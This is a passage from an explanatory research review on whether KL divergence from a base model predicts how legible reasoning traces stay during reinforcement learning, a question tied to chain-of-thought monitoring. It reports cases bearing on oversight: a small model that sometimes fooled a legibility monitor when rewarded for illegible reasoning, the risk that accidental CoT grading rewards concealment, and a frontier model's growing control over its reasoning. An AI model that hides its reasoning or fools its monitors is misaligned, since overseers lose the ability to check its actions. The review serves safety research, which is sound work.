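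Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether complete traces were correct. In mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after they controlled for length. They attribute this to the small models' lack of scientific knowledge, so a weak reader may fail even on a clear trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* uses a related test in which reader models guess the answer from a cut-off trace without seeing the problem.

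### Human readers

None of these tests involved people, who may need different things from a trace than a small language model does. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about the timing of events in a passage. Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace.

| Kind of trace | "I understood the reasoning", out of 5 | Mental demand, out of 5 |
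|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's original traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces generated by an algorithm | 4.56 | 2.31 |

R1's traces got the worst ratings, although they were the most useful for training three of the four smaller models in the study. Emmons and colleagues' grader had scored R1 at 99.2%, on different questions. The results are compatible, because a person can find a long, wandering trace exhausting even when every sentence makes sense. The summaries were limited to 100 words, so length may explain much of their advantage.

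People's ratings of a trace may not predict how well they can use it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 people checked a model's solutions to four mathematical word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. About half the people saw ordinary reasoning, and the rest saw reasoning divided into self-contained steps, with links between steps that depended on each other. The second group gave its version higher ratings for ease of use (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69) and usefulness. But that group judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for readers of ordinary reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. The structured traces were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out their benefits.

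### Which steps influenced the answer

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own text. The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple mathematics problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the removed sentence as influential. They then gave 80 people 50 questions each, asking them to pick the influential sentence from four options.

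The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, and no participant reached 50% overall. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

Identifying the influential sentence in a trace is much harder than following the trace. In one problem about a runner, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan its next move instead of restating that each sprint was 60 metres. A reader could understand all the arithmetic and still have no reason to choose that sentence. The test therefore seems closer to a test of faithfulness than of legibility.

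In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models as the readers. They defined a step's importance as how much it changes the probability that the model reaches the trace's final answer, which they estimated by sampling 50 new continuations from each point in a trace. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first doubt had no effect, but the second led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the probability of the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%.

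Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The best untrained judge's score for finding these steps was about one-ninth of the ceiling, which is the score a perfect judge could expect given the noise in the estimates. Training raised the judges' scores to about half the ceiling on solutions with wrong answers, but to only 10% to 20% of it on solutions with correct answers. Du and colleagues conclude that the text reveals only part of a step's importance.

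Their measure can also disagree with ordinary logic. A necessary calculation that the model is certain to carry out correctly has no importance, because it doesn't change the probability of the answer. A judge that picked it as essential would be wrong by this measure, even though a mathematician would agree with the judge. A high legibility score does not establish which steps influenced the answer, and findings about faithfulness under a KL penalty cannot replace findings about readability.

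### What a fair comparison with KL requires

Researchers testing KL as a proxy for readability should compute it on the same traces they give to readers, because sampling settings affect both measures. Jose noticed, for instance, that a low temperature reduced illegible text.

The same version of one grader should also score every trace, using the same prompt and no information about which checkpoint wrote the trace. It should score the base model's own traces as well, where the KL is zero, to show how readable the text was before training. People should then read a sample of traces from across the range of scores, rate them, and use them for a task such as finding a planted error.

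Task difficulty can create a false link between KL and readability. Suppose traces for easy problems average 0.01 nats per token and 2% of them are illegible, while traces for hard problems average 0.03 nats per token and 10% are illegible. In the combined data, KL would seem to predict illegibility even if the two were unrelated among traces for the same problem. Comparing several traces per problem removes this effect. Grading only correct answers can bring it back, because a checkpoint that solves harder problems adds traces from those problems to its sample. Researchers can limit the comparison to problems that every checkpoint solves and report the rest separately. They should also compare traces of similar length, since length affects total KL, transfer utility and reading effort.

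The sample must be large enough to detect small changes, especially when nearly all traces are legible. If 1% of traces are illegible at one checkpoint and 3% at another, researchers would need about 770 independent traces from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers also have to check that the model is being served correctly. With open models, the safest approach is to run the weights themselves and compare any hosted version with that copy. *Token Arena* (2026) checks hosted models by computing the KL divergence between the token probabilities from the provider and from the developer's own service on 1,024 fixed prompts. This KL does not involve the base model. *DiFR* (2025) checks a provider's chosen tokens against a local copy, using about 500,000 tokens per provider. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such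 as different formatting around the user's message, so researchers should investigate it before discarding the data. Accuracy tests are a useful second check, and Jose later wrote that the original study should have run them on each provider. They can still miss occasional corruption, which is why Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after a fault in its own service.

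## Does reasoning become harder to read as the model moves away from its base?

No known published study plots KL from the base model against a readability score for the same traces. Researchers tend to measure one or the other. For example, Wang and colleagues' KL curves show where in a response the trained and base models differ, but not whether the text there is harder to follow.

Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's own confidence largely predicts where the KL will be high. Given one position from the 10% with the highest KL and one from the rest, confidence could be used to tell which was which 98% of the time in the best case, compared with 50% for guessing. Harder problems probably make the base model less confident, so task difficulty could easily create the false link between KL and readability described earlier.

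Julian H, RohanS and colleagues started from legibility in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a study for SPAR, a research mentorship program. They argue that monitoring reasoning can be a core part of AI safety only if advances in capability do not badly degrade it.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, by Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller, is the most direct attempt to connect a KL divergence with unreadable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems and train small models on mathematics problems. Their examples of drift range from mild to severe. One is a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Another is a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

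### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a policy as

language drift = average over prompts of KL(human || policy)

Here "human" means the distribution of traces and answers that people would write in response to a prompt. The paper treats this distribution as fixed but unknown, because nobody can compute it. It compares drift to forgetting, in that a policy has drifted to the extent that it has forgotten how to write like a person.

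Unlike the KL in a training log, this definition of drift compares the policy with human language itself, which a base model only approximates. It also reverses the direction of the divergence, so drift is high when the policy rarely writes what people often write. The definition covers both the trace and the final answer, which matters in the third theorem.

### Outcome rewards set no limit on drift

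For the proofs, Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as a series of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls, and an SFT run as a series in which the model never gets worse, on average, at predicting the training examples. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability.

Under Theorem 1, RLVR runs from any starting model can end with any amount of drift. The proof uses a policy that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Blending this policy with the starting model never lowers the reward, because the policy's answers are always right. As the policy's share of the blend approaches 100%, the blend writes almost nothing else, and the drift grows without limit.

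Suppose people explain a certain solution in plain sentences 99.9% of the time and in shorthand 0.1% of the time. The table shows what happens as a policy moves to shorthand.

| Policy's share of shorthand | KL(human \|\| policy) | KL(policy \|\| human) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |
| 99.9% | 6.89 nats | 6.89 nats |
| 99.9999% | 13.79 nats | 6.91 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 6.91 nats |

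A reader would barely notice the difference between the last three policies, yet the drift rises from 6.89 nats to infinity. Under the paper's assumptions, only KL(human || policy) can grow without limit. The divergence in the direction that training logs use levels off at ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. For long traces, the equivalent ceiling could be thousands of nats, so it would not constrain the policy in practice.

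The drift is infinite because the policy no longer produces some ordinary text. A policy that always gave the same clear, human-sounding explanation would also have infinite drift, because it would never produce any other explanation. Theorem 1 would still hold if the proof used the clearest available trace instead of the strange one.

The theorem also proves only that such runs are possible. The proof goes directly to the strange policy, while real training can reinforce only responses that the current policy samples. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was rewarded for solving mathematics problems correctly with reasoning that did not look like mathematics a person could understand. The model sometimes fooled the monitor judging its reasoning. Against a stronger monitor, training did not produce reasoning that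 was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 steps and a billion generated tokens. A larger model might succeed, but illegible reasoning was hard to find in this experiment even when it was rewarded.

### Imitation sets a limit that can be very high

Theorem 2 states that the drift of an SFT run cannot exceed a fixed limit, which depends on the starting model and the training examples. Sullivan and Koller split the drift into two parts. KL(human || examples) is constant, because training does not change the examples. The other part measures how much less probable human text is under the model than among the examples. For a given prompt, it is at most

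r × KL(examples || model) + r

where r is the largest factor by which any text is more probable in human language than among the examples. SFT never raises the average KL(examples || model), so the drift has a ceiling.

The ceiling could be far too high to limit drift in practice. The ratios of all the tokens in a text multiply, so r can be enormous even when the texts are short. And if the examples are unreadable, the model can become unreadable without exceeding the ceiling. If all but one in a million of the examples were in shorthand, a model that imitated them perfectly would drift by the 13.79 nats shown in the table. Sullivan and Koller themselves point out that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

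### More reward requires more drift, but not stranger language

According to Theorem 3, whatever limit developers place on drift, a policy beyond that limit can earn a higher reward. The perfect policy gives only the right answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the perfect policy's drift is infinite. Sullivan and Koller blend a little of the perfect policy into the best policy within the limit. The blend earns more reward than the best policy within the limit, so it must lie outside the limit.

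They conclude that developers cannot prevent language drift while maximizing reward, which suggests "that CoT monitorability cannot be improved without harming performance" in RLVR on the hardest tasks. But the extra drift can come entirely from giving fewer wrong answers. For example, suppose people solve a type of problem correctly 90% of the time, and a policy learns to write their correct solutions more often and their wrong ones less often, without changing a word in any of them.

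| Policy's wrong answers | KL(human \|\| policy) | KL(policy \|\| human) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.37 nats | 0.10 nats |
| One in a million | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |
| None | infinite | 0.11 nats |

The last policy earns the highest possible reward and writes only what a person would have written, but by the paper's definition it has drifted infinitely far from the base model.

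Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers alone could account for the drift in Theorem 3, but argue that such drift still changes the language. They say that if a policy kept writing people's faulty reasoning on a problem most people get wrong, but followed it with the correct answer, it would be using the words in a new sense. Those traces would certainly be misleading, but the policy in the table avoids the problem by dropping the faulty reasoning along with the wrong answers.

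Their argument is more persuasive for problems that people almost never solve. Readable solutions may exist, but if the policy hardly ever samples one, training may find a strange solution first. They say that the theorems do not establish how much drift training needs in practice.

They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. If the base model can already solve a task, training only has to make its successful responses more frequent, and RL's Razor suggests that training will make this smaller change. If the base model cannot solve it, the policy has to find new behaviour, which may include new ways of using words.

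### Three small models learn school mathematics

To test this hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with written solutions. They trained one version of each model with RLVR, using DAPO, and another with SFT on the written solutions. They searched for the best settings for each combination of model and method, then trained each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs.

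To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace without seeing the problem and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

For example, one trace contains "Sarah spends 3 × $4 = $12 on notebooks, and 2 × $2 = $4 on pens", followed by the sum of the two amounts. A reader who has seen both amounts can guess the total of $16 before it appears.

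The trained models' accuracy could distort this test. If a model makes an arithmetic error after the cut, a good reader will predict the correct result and fail to match the model's answer. SFT produced more accurate Llama and Gemma models than RLVR did, so Sullivan and Koller made a second comparison using SFT checkpoints that were about as accurate as the RLVR models. For Qwen, where RLVR was more accurate, they chose earlier RLVR checkpoints instead.

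Each legibility figure in the table is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative figure means the RLVR traces were less legible than the SFT traces.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model correct on its first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model correct on its last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Correct after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
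| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap with sibling models as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Gap with sibling models as readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The base models have two accuracy figures because they often answered the question and then went on to invent and answer more. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering the question.

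RLVR traces were less legible than SFT traces for Llama and Gemma, even when the models were matched for accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference. This pattern fits the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift, but the evidence comes from only three models, and Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining. The gap was larger for Llama than for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's low success rate, because a model that is rarely rewarded gets few useful updates and cannot move far from its base.

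The signs of these figures are easier to interpret than their sizes, which depend on the scale of the horizontal axis. If each tenth of a trace counts as one unit, −0.24 means that readers guessed correctly about 3 percentage points less often on average. If the whole trace counts as one unit, it means about 27 points less often. The first scale is more likely. On the second, Qwen's 0.56 would mean an average difference of about 62 points, which is implausible because Sullivan and Koller expected little difference over the first half of a trace.

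In the tests with sibling models, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method. RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another's reasoning than SFT runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RLVR run had drifted in its own direction, and they warn that a model trained on the same data may be no better at monitoring another's reasoning. But the SFT runs all imitated the same written solutions, so we would expect them to follow one another's reasoning. The RLVR runs had no shared style to imitate, and could have developed different habits without any of them being strange.

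Sullivan and Koller's sample traces suggest the drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog, and the RLVR-trained Llama calls this "the total cost of the dog". In another, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the model writes the subtraction backwards, as "2 - 25 = 23". Both solutions contain careless wording or notation, but they are in fluent English, easy to follow, and reach the right answer. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models became as illegible as some frontier models.

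They also checked that the models were using their traces by replacing a trace with one from a different problem. The probability of the original answer dropped, by 0.3 or more in most runs.

### Why the experiment does not test KL

Sullivan and Koller could not compute a trace's distance from human language in this experiment, so they used legibility as a proxy. They reasoned that a trace is closer to human language if an outside reader can follow it more easily. Because they did not measure KL divergence, the experiment assumes the link between KL and readability and cannot provide evidence for it.

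It also compares RLVR and SFT with each other, not with the base model. The same gap would appear if RLVR had left legibility unchanged and SFT had improved it. This is plausible because the SFT models were imitating tidy solutions written to explain each step. Running the same test on the base model's traces would show which method had changed legibility, and in which direction.

KL measurements might even show that the models further from the base wrote more legible traces. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than SFT does, and Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed far more positions in a trace. If the same was true of Llama and Gemma, SFT moved them further from the base but towards clear worked solutions, which made their traces easier to read.

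The 30 runs would make a good test of KL as a proxy. Sullivan and Koller have published their code, so other researchers could repeat the training, score each trace with that run's base model, and compare the KL with the readers' success. Comparing the five RLVR runs of one model would be especially informative because they share a base model, a task and a training method. Five runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but intermediate checkpoints would add data points for each run.

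### Monitorability improves early in training

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked monitorability over 800 steps of training on several kinds of data. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, two small models that could already write long reasoning traces, and rewarded only the accuracy and format of the answers.

In most of the tests, the prompt contained a hint, and a separate monitor judged from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56. The table shows average changes for the two models on science, code and general questions.

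| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose at first with every kind of data, then mostly levelled off. The early gains may be somewhat inflated, because they are measured at the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and some checkpoints will score well by luck. Some declines also don't show in the averages. For example, when Qwen3-4B trained only on science, its monitorability on code fell significantly.

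Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models concentrating probability on fewer wordings and to increased attention to the prompt. They found less evidence that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. Concentrating probability in this way can itself raise the KL from the starting model, as it did in the earlier two-token example. KL and monitorability may well have risen together early in these runs.

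Longer training did not necessarily make the models harder to monitor, and the type of training data mattered more than the number of steps. Xiong and colleagues trained the models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. The best monitorability score in this longer run was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for runs that never included instruction-following data.

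These results are about monitorability, which can improve without clearer writing, for example if the model mentions the hint more often. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to legibility, which is whether a verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning. It also measures how much the reasoning affects the model's final answer. According to its title, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the reasoning will be verifiable or that it will matter to the final answer.

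In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the frontier models of that time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. The researchers studied two indirect signs of lower monitorability: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase this control. Base models that were better at predicting text and models with certain changes in architecture could do more without written reasoning. OpenAI expects that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as the models grow more capable.

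If a better base model needs fewer written steps, the models trained from it may leave more out of their traces. KL would not measure this change from one generation to the next, because each policy's KL is measured from its own base.

### The dispute over o3's vocabulary

The best-known examples of strange reasoning come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Published excerpts from its traces contain repeated words with no obvious meaning, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Many people took this as an example of how reinforcement learning for capability affects a model's language.

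A researcher who initially held this view changed it after seeing traces from o3 checkpoints that predated the model's safety training. Those traces mostly lacked the extreme repetition. OpenAI's safety training included SFT directly on reasoning traces, and the researcher now thinks this stage caused much of the meaningless repetition. The earlier traces still did not read like ordinary English, and the model had already invented terms and given existing words new meanings. The researcher attributes the new meanings to reinforcement learning. The researcher also expects traces to become compressed, because developers commonly penalize length.

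One contributor to the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, a set of notes on chain of thought, suspects that the excerpts people see are only the strangest one in a thousand or so. The same contributor thinks later GPT-5 models write in a similar way because OpenAI trained them partly on o3's output. If so, their strange wording comes partly from o3 and is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. The contributor also expects OpenAI to drop the style eventually because it has no benefit.

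A single KL figure for the finished o3 could not settle this dispute, because it would combine the effects of reinforcement learning and safety training. Researchers would need to measure both KL and legibility before and after safety training. If KL rose mainly during reinforcement learning while legibility fell mainly during safety training, KL would be a poor proxy for legibility. Researchers would also need to choose excerpts at random, since hand-picked ones cannot show how common strange wording is at either stage.

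Some developers have also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, which could have influenced how the traces were worded. OpenAI found that this had happened with several of its models and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic made a similar mistake with several of its models. A grader that sees the reasoning might reward clearer prose or more careful concealment, so these models' traces are less reliable evidence of what outcome rewards do alone.

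### Compressed reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the raw reasoning of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI could generally understand the reasoning, but more of the phrases had unclear meanings. It expects some of these to make sense with the right context, such as the names that OpenAI uses for its levels of cybersecurity risk.

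This description includes no legibility scores or rates of unclear phrases, so it cannot show how large the change was. AISI also looked only at responses to single prompts, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of longer tasks, where Astra works as an agent and monitoring matters most.

Astra may compress its reasoning partly because it needs fewer written steps. AISI estimated the difficulty, in minutes of work, of competition mathematics problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

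Astra can also control its reasoning better than Sol. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability increased especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase. It was still looking for the cause when it published the card. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as being "deeply worried by the trend".

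The increase in control during training is the card's closest thing to evidence that reasoning changes as a model moves away from its base. But following an instruction about style is different from writing illegibly by default. AISI also compared finished models, not checkpoints from one training run. Astra and Sol may have different base models, so even measuring each model's KL divergence from its base would not show whether that distance caused the compression.

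AISI's description may not apply to OpenAI's current models, because the company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

Frontier developers do not appear to publish KL from the base model. OpenAI breaks down its monitorability results for GPT-6 Astra by reasoning length and by what the monitor can see, but includes no measure of distance from the base. Outside researchers cannot calculate it because they lack both the base model's weights and a full set of raw traces. OpenAI already tracks across Astra's training how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored. It could score the traces from the same checkpoints for legibility and run them through the base model to calculate the KL.

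## When is KL divergence high while the reasoning stays readable?

A policy's KL divergence from its base model can be high even when every sentence in its traces is clear. The policy may have become more predictable, or it may have learned to stop after answering, to reason in a new tone, or to write in another language. Any of these changes can add several nats to a trace's KL divergence.

### A more predictable policy

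KL has two parts. A token's surprisal under the base model is −ln base(token), which is 0.69 nats for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 nats for one with a probability of one in a thousand. The log-ratio ln[policy(token) / base(token)] is that surprisal minus −ln policy(token). Averaging over the policy's tokens gives

KL(policy || base) = average surprisal of the policy's text under the base model − entropy of the policy

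KL divergence from the base model rises when the policy writes less probable tokens, but also when its choices become less varied. Suppose that at one point the base model gives the word "so" a probability of 0.5 and an odd word a probability of 0.001, and splits the rest equally among five other connectives. One policy always writes "so". Another writes the odd word 16.5% of the time and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.69 nats at that point, although the first never writes the odd word.

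| Who writes the text | Average surprisal under the base model | Writer's entropy | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Policy that always writes "so" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy that often writes the odd word | 2.39 | 1.70 | 0.69 |

The two policies have the same KL, but the first has become more ordinary than the base model and the second stranger. If a policy always chose the most likely word at 100 such positions in a trace and matched the base model elsewhere, its total KL would be 69 nats without any unusual words. Researchers who compute the exact KL at each position already have both parts and could report them separately.

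This kind of sharpening is easy to see at the start of a response. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem and found an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the RL-trained model. Someone who reads only one response would not notice the repetition.

Too much sharpening can still damage the text. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening without any training, by sampling whole responses from the base model with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the original probabilities. On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The method raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 percentage points, but models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher still. It brought no consistent accuracy gain on AIME.

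### More right answers from the same solutions

Reinforcement learning selects for correct answers, unlike a general preference for probable text. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the questions that trained models solved with those that their starting models solved. They sampled each model up to thousands of times per question and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was correct. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models solved 93% to 99% of the questions that their starting models solved. At most 2% of the questions a trained model solved were ones its starting model had not.

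On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the model solved every puzzle both before and after training.

A policy's KL from the base model rises even if the policy only drops the base model's wrong responses and adds no new wording. If the policy is always right, its KL is at least 2.1 nats on a question that the base model gets right 12% of the time, and at least 9.0 nats on one that the base model gets right once in 8,192 attempts.

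Training can improve accuracy while making the text less predictable to the base model. For example, if there is one right response and one wrong one, and training raises the chance of the right one from 10% to 50%, average surprisal under the base model rises from 0.33 to 1.20 nats and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. The KL is 0.51 nats, but only because the policy gives a clear solution that was rare in the base model more often. A rise in surprisal is therefore a reason to read the traces, but it doesn't prove that they have become strange.

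Wu and colleagues found that real models differ in this respect. They measured entropy over tokens and over the final answers to each question.

| Trained model | Token entropy before | Token entropy after | Answer entropy before | Answer entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
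| DAPO-32B | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.61 |

All four models became more consistent in their answers, but token-level entropy fell only in AceReason and Skywork. That fall could explain part of their KL. KL is never negative, so average surprisal under the starting model must be at least as high as the trained model's entropy. Since entropy did not fall in ProRL and DAPO-32B, their divergence has to come from tokens that had lower probability under the starting model. Those tokens could still be clear, such as the first words of a rarer method.

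Most of the starting models in the six comparisons had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so the results are weak evidence about the distance from a true base model. Wu and colleagues also counted solved questions without grading the wording, so their results can't show whether the reasoning stayed readable. A policy could solve the same questions as before and explain them in shorthand.

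Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell early checkpoints from late ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to 0.5 on the reasoning steps.

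If the model's output changed in the same places as its activations, most of its KL would come from the answer and the reasoning would read as before. But activations are only indirect evidence about wording, and a gain of 3.3 percentage points suggests that training did not change this model much.

### Stopping and answer format

A base model often continues after it has answered the question. Training can correct this by raising the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the right moment. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.98, the KL at that position is

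0.98 × ln(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.98) = 3.7 nats

In a 100-token solution, this one choice adds 0.037 nats to the per-token average. The end-of-sequence token does not appear in the text people read.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the three models in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, gained 59 percentage points on GSM8K. Learning to stop could account for 41 of them, because the base model had already answered 41% of the problems correctly before it went on generating text.

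Qwen was also the model whose RLVR traces were about as legible as its SFT traces. This does not prove that training left legibility unchanged, because there are no scores for the base model's own traces. But a solution that ends at its answer is surely no harder to follow than one that continues into unrelated problems.

Answer formats can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues used Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers, and found that the base model often gave a usable answer in the wrong form. Asked for a palindrome, it might write "k h g a g h k" when the checker required "khgaghk". Asked for the prime factors of 561, it might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker required only "3 × 11 × 17". The trained model, which had practised on these puzzles, generally used the required form. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the checking so that these differences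 would not count as reasoning failures.

KL has no such adjustment. If the base model puts spaces between the letters 99% of the time and the policy never does, the policy's KL from the base model is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though a person could read either version.

### A new style of reasoning

Reasoning models often adopt a conversational style, which Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, describe in detail for DeepSeek-R1. They found that its traces follow a regular pattern:

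1. The model restates the problem and says what it needs to find.
2. It breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. Marjanović and colleagues call this the bloom cycle, and it is usually the longest.
3. It reconsiders that answer, often several times, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".
4. It says that it is confident and gives a final answer.

To check this description, they had GPT-4o label 400 traces by stage, using human-written rules and examples, and then inspected the labels. The traces covered mathematics, misleading context, confusing sentences and harmful questions. The first and last stages took about the same time in all four tasks. Most of the variation came from how long the model spent reconsidering.

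In one trace, the model works on a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. It quickly reaches the answer, three bolts, but then repeatedly goes back over what "half that much" could refer to. A base model trained on ordinary solutions would rarely produce this repetition, though the text is easy to follow.

Zhang and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of what such a style costs in KL. Their RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, in responses of 6,504 tokens on average. Their base model wrote it 0.3 times in 3,248 tokens, which would be 0.6 times in a response as long as the RL-trained model's. Suppose that each model writes the word at a constant rate and that the base model doesn't adapt to the policy's style. The KL per response is then

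5.7 × ln(5.7/0.6) − 5.7 + 0.6 = 7.7 nats

This averages only about 0.001 nats per token, but the total is more than the 6.2 nats from an invented code word in an earlier example. A second "Wait" is probably easier to predict than the first, so the actual divergence may be lower.

The style can still tire a reader. Marjanović and colleagues use "rumination" to describe DeepSeek-R1's repeated rechecking of its work. In a problem about seating eight people at a round table, the model reached the correct answer of 720 in its first cycle, then got 240 and later 480, and was still comparing methods in its twentieth cycle. Each sentence is clear, but the reader has to keep track of three competing answers. This may be one reason the people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found DeepSeek-R1's traces so demanding. Marjanović and colleagues also report that the model sometimes produced nonsensical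 text when its input or its own reasoning became very long.

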